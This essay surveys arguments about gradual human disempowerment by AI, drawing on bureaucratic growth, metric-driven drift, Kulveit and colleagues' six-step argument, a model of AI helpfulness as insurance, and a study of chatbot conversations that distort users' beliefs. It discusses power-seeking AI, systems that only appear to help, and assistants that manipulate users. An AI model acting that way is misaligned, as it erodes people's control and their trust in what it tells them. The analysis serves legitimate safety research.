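In 2019, Drexler expected large collections of AI services to preserve themselves and gather resources, as a single agent might. He attributed this to people's ordinary incentives to build each part that way. He called these tendencies tropisms, after the biological term for growth such as a plant's bending towards light, which happens without the plant wanting anything. Developers make self-driving cars that avoid crashes, users keep software that is useful, and companies earn money by selling services, so the whole collection tends to last, improve and grow.

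Drexler warned against mistaking these tendencies for a will. An economy, for example, grows without planning to. This matters for control because an agent whose path is blocked will look for another, whereas a tendency of this kind should weaken once people remove the incentive behind it. However, that incentive may be hard to remove if it is spread across thousands of contracts, each of which somebody wants to keep.

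In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler puts more weight on selection. Developers and customers keep the AI systems that seem useful and pleasing, much as farmers breed docile cattle. He argues that this selection does not by default produce a drive to survive, but can still do great harm. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement do what companies selected them to do, and have contributed to addiction and polarisation.

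### Why offices grow

Scholars of bureaucracy have long disagreed about whether an office grows only if someone wants it to. The economist William Niskanen thought it did. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he argued that officials seek larger budgets because their pay, power and reputation tend to rise with them. Unlike parliament, officials know what their work costs, and they can make parliament a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

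Suppose the first fraud check is worth 100 euros to the public, the value of a check falls by 1 euro with every further thousand, and each check costs 40 euros. Parliament should buy 60,000 checks, which are worth 4.2 million euros and cost 2.4 million. But officials who only have to avoid an overall loss can ask for 120,000, which are worth 4.8 million and cost the same, so the public gains nothing. Niskanen later revised the theory to say that officials care most about the part of the budget they can spend freely. Both versions depend on officials having a motive, and a program with no stake in its budget would not request the extra checks unless somebody had designed it to.

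In a partly satirical 1955 essay, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson described how a bureaucracy can grow through its officials' small personal motives, even if none of them wants it to be bigger. An overworked official asks for two subordinates, because sharing the work with a colleague would create a rival. The subordinates later want assistants of their own, and soon seven people are busy revising one another's drafts of what one person used to write. Parkinson noted that the number of officials at the British Admiralty rose from 2,000 in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928, while the number of large warships in service fell by two-thirds.

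Growth can happen with even less motive than that. Suppose a ministry's forms contain 1,000 questions, and nobody wants them to be longer. Each year, the forms' designers add 100 questions and delete 100 as experiments. The ministry restores half of the deleted questions because some program turns out to need the answers, but it drops only a tenth of the new ones. The forms gain 90 questions and lose 50, so they grow by 4% in the first year. At that rate, they would double in length in about 18 years.

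### The case-closing loop

The direction in which a system drifts depends largely on what people measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would make people much better at getting what they can measure, but not equally better at getting what they want. A police force might, for example, reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. Christiano thought this could lead to a slow catastrophe with no sudden takeover. In the second half of the essay, he added that training might favour systems that seek influence, which is closer to the usual fear of power-seeking AI.

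A hypothetical benefit agency shows how the slow version could work. The agency has a large backlog and a million minutes of working time a month. Deciding a claim takes 10 minutes, but one claim in five has conflicting income figures, and checking them with an employer takes another 50. In half of these cases, the tax record is out of date and the agency wrongly refuses the claim unless someone checks.

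Every year, suppliers offer versions of the claims program that, for innocent reasons, check somewhat more or fewer of the conflicts. One supplier, for instance, drops calls to employers who rarely answer. The agency tests the versions and keeps whichever closes the most claims.

| Year | Conflicts checked | Claims closed per month | Wrongful refusals per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 52,632 | 526 |
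| 1 | 70% | 58,824 | 1,765 |
| 2 | 50% | 66,667 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 30% | 76,923 | 5,385 |
| 4 | 10% | 90,909 | 8,182 |

After four years, the agency closes 73% more claims and wrongly refuses more than fifteen times as many people. The agency and its yearly selection may together count as an agent that closes claims under Kenton and colleagues' test. But nobody intended the wrongful refusals, and no program was designed to produce them.

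The results can also feed back into the process. Someone who is wrongly refused may apply again, and a second quick refusal counts as another closed claim. If suppliers train the next version on past decisions, it will learn that conflicting figures usually lead to a refusal. By then, the staff who used to call employers will have moved to other work.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which a useful measure becomes harmful when people optimize for it too strongly. Here, the number of closed claims was a reasonable measure while suppliers were removing real delays, but it became a bad one once skipping checks was the easiest way to save time.

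The agency could reverse the drift by changing the score. With these figures, versions that check more would win every year if the agency subtracted more than five closed claims for each wrongful refusal. But it can only do this for refusals it knows were wrong. If successful appeals reveal only one in ten, it would have to subtract more than 50 closed claims for each one revealed. The Danish managers whom Roehl and Crompvoets interviewed would have had trouble applying such a score, because they could not easily tell which decisions were wrong.

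### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a whole society could drift in a similar way. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them on course deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
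3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens, even to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and workers receive about 60% of national income, so companies mostly pay people to make things that people want. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and a smaller share of production would go toward what ordinary people want. People might still be richer than they are now. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they reserve "absolute" disempowerment for cases where people struggle to afford land, energy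 or food.

States have also needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue, known as rentier states, need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order, and help a government stop protests before they grow. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions which treat human judgement as a costly bottleneck will remove it, so people could keep votes and formal powers that no longer matter.

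Culture works differently because ideas spread by being copied. Until now, an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, that limit would no longer apply.

One healthy system may not be able to rescue the others. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this remedy would only shift the burden onto the state.

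### A model of dependence

The 2025 paper offers historical parallels but no formal model. Lo and Zhao (2026) supply one for part of the argument in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They ask when competition between families of AI systems would favour families that help people, even though helping takes resources a family could use to make more copies of itself.

Their answer depends on shared failures. Copies of one model can all fail at once, after a faulty update, for example, and they may need people to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helping works like insurance. In the simplest version, people always recognise the helpful systems and offer nothing except repairs. The share of its activity that a successful family devotes to helping is then

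p ÷ c − (1 − p) × a

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, c is the fraction of resources that helping costs, and a is how well the systems can restore themselves compared with how well people can restore them. Suppose p is 2% and c is 5%:

- If the systems cannot restore themselves, the share is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 40%.
- If they can do it 20% as well as people can, it is 40% − 0.98 × 20% = 20.4%.
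- If they can do it 41% as well, it falls to zero.

Mistakes by people also lower the share. If the systems cannot restore themselves, and people restore 90% of the helpful ones and 10% of the others, a fuller version of the formula gives a share of about 28%.

The model supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that dependence can protect people and that autonomy erodes this protection, but in the model being needed is not enough. If AI systems make people better off and every family benefits equally, the families that contributed nothing grow faster. Punishment does not easily solve this problem, since harsh penalties combined with poor inspections can favour systems that only appear to help. Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful systems harm people and that families compete much as species do. Their results follow from these assumptions and do not show what is likely to happen.

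### Could people still change course?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence that people have no realistic way to restore. Some critics think that the claim that people couldn't restore their influence tacitly assumes ordinary misaligned AI. They argue that if every system obeyed its owner, voters and shareholders who disliked the results could order the systems to stop. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system lets people correct it, would solve this problem.

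Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions. A claims program might obey the ministry rather than the claimant, and the ministry may be reluctant to change course. An insurer that required a week of human review for every claim could lose its customers to one that paid within a minute.

This reply explains why changing course might be hard, but not why it would be impossible. If AI systems remain obedient, one reason people could still be unable to change course is that they have forgotten how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to examine the bowel detected 21% fewer precancerous growths once it was taken away. The paper's model of skill loss predicts a sudden collapse once AI becomes capable enough, and suggests that doing 20% of tasks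 without AI would preserve most human ability. The exact threshold is only a prediction, but a ministry could easily try the remedy by having caseworkers decide one claim in five by hand.

Another possibility is that a few people keep control of AI and refuse to share it. Most people would then have lost control, even though humanity as a whole had not. It would make little difference to someone whose benefit payments had stopped whether the system was controlled by nobody or by a dozen officials she could not vote out.

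### Would AI advisers raise the alarm?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and that powerful AI could help them solve it. For instance, a shareholder's assistant could point out that a proposed reform would make her vote worthless, and she would have a selfish reason to listen. The post even warns that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

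This assumes that people want such advice and that developers build assistants that give it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of the opposite in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used AI to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged.

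Users rated the flagged conversations more favorably than average, so a company that trained its assistant on such ratings could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study covers individuals talking to a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about whether institutions are drifting.

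Even honest advice may leave people weaker. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person can keep the same goals while the results they could secure without the adviser get worse.

Advisers would probably help most with problems that people can solve alone. The insurer's assistant could warn that human review is disappearing across the industry, but an insurer that restored review on its own would still lose customers. The assistants could help the companies draft a common rule, but the companies, or a government, would still have to agree to it.

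### An old problem

People who see AI as a social technology doubt that humans ever had much control to lose. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the "Singularity", when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies have grown vast since then, and they often operate without regard for the people they affect. People regularly talk as if these systems had intentions, but they have none.

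Kulveit and colleagues accept that states and markets have done terrible things, but argue that even the worst governments needed soldiers, clerks and farmers. This gave people some influence and meant that systems that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed. Whether AI would remove that limit depends on how completely it replaces human work. The comparison with earlier upheavals holds up fairly well if AI replaces most office jobs but goes no further, but there is no close historical parallel if it can also run the farms, factories and armies.

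Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

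These examples show that people are unlikely to accept such a change quietly, though Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed them to write. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of leverage, so resistance is likely to work better while employers and governments still depend on human labour.
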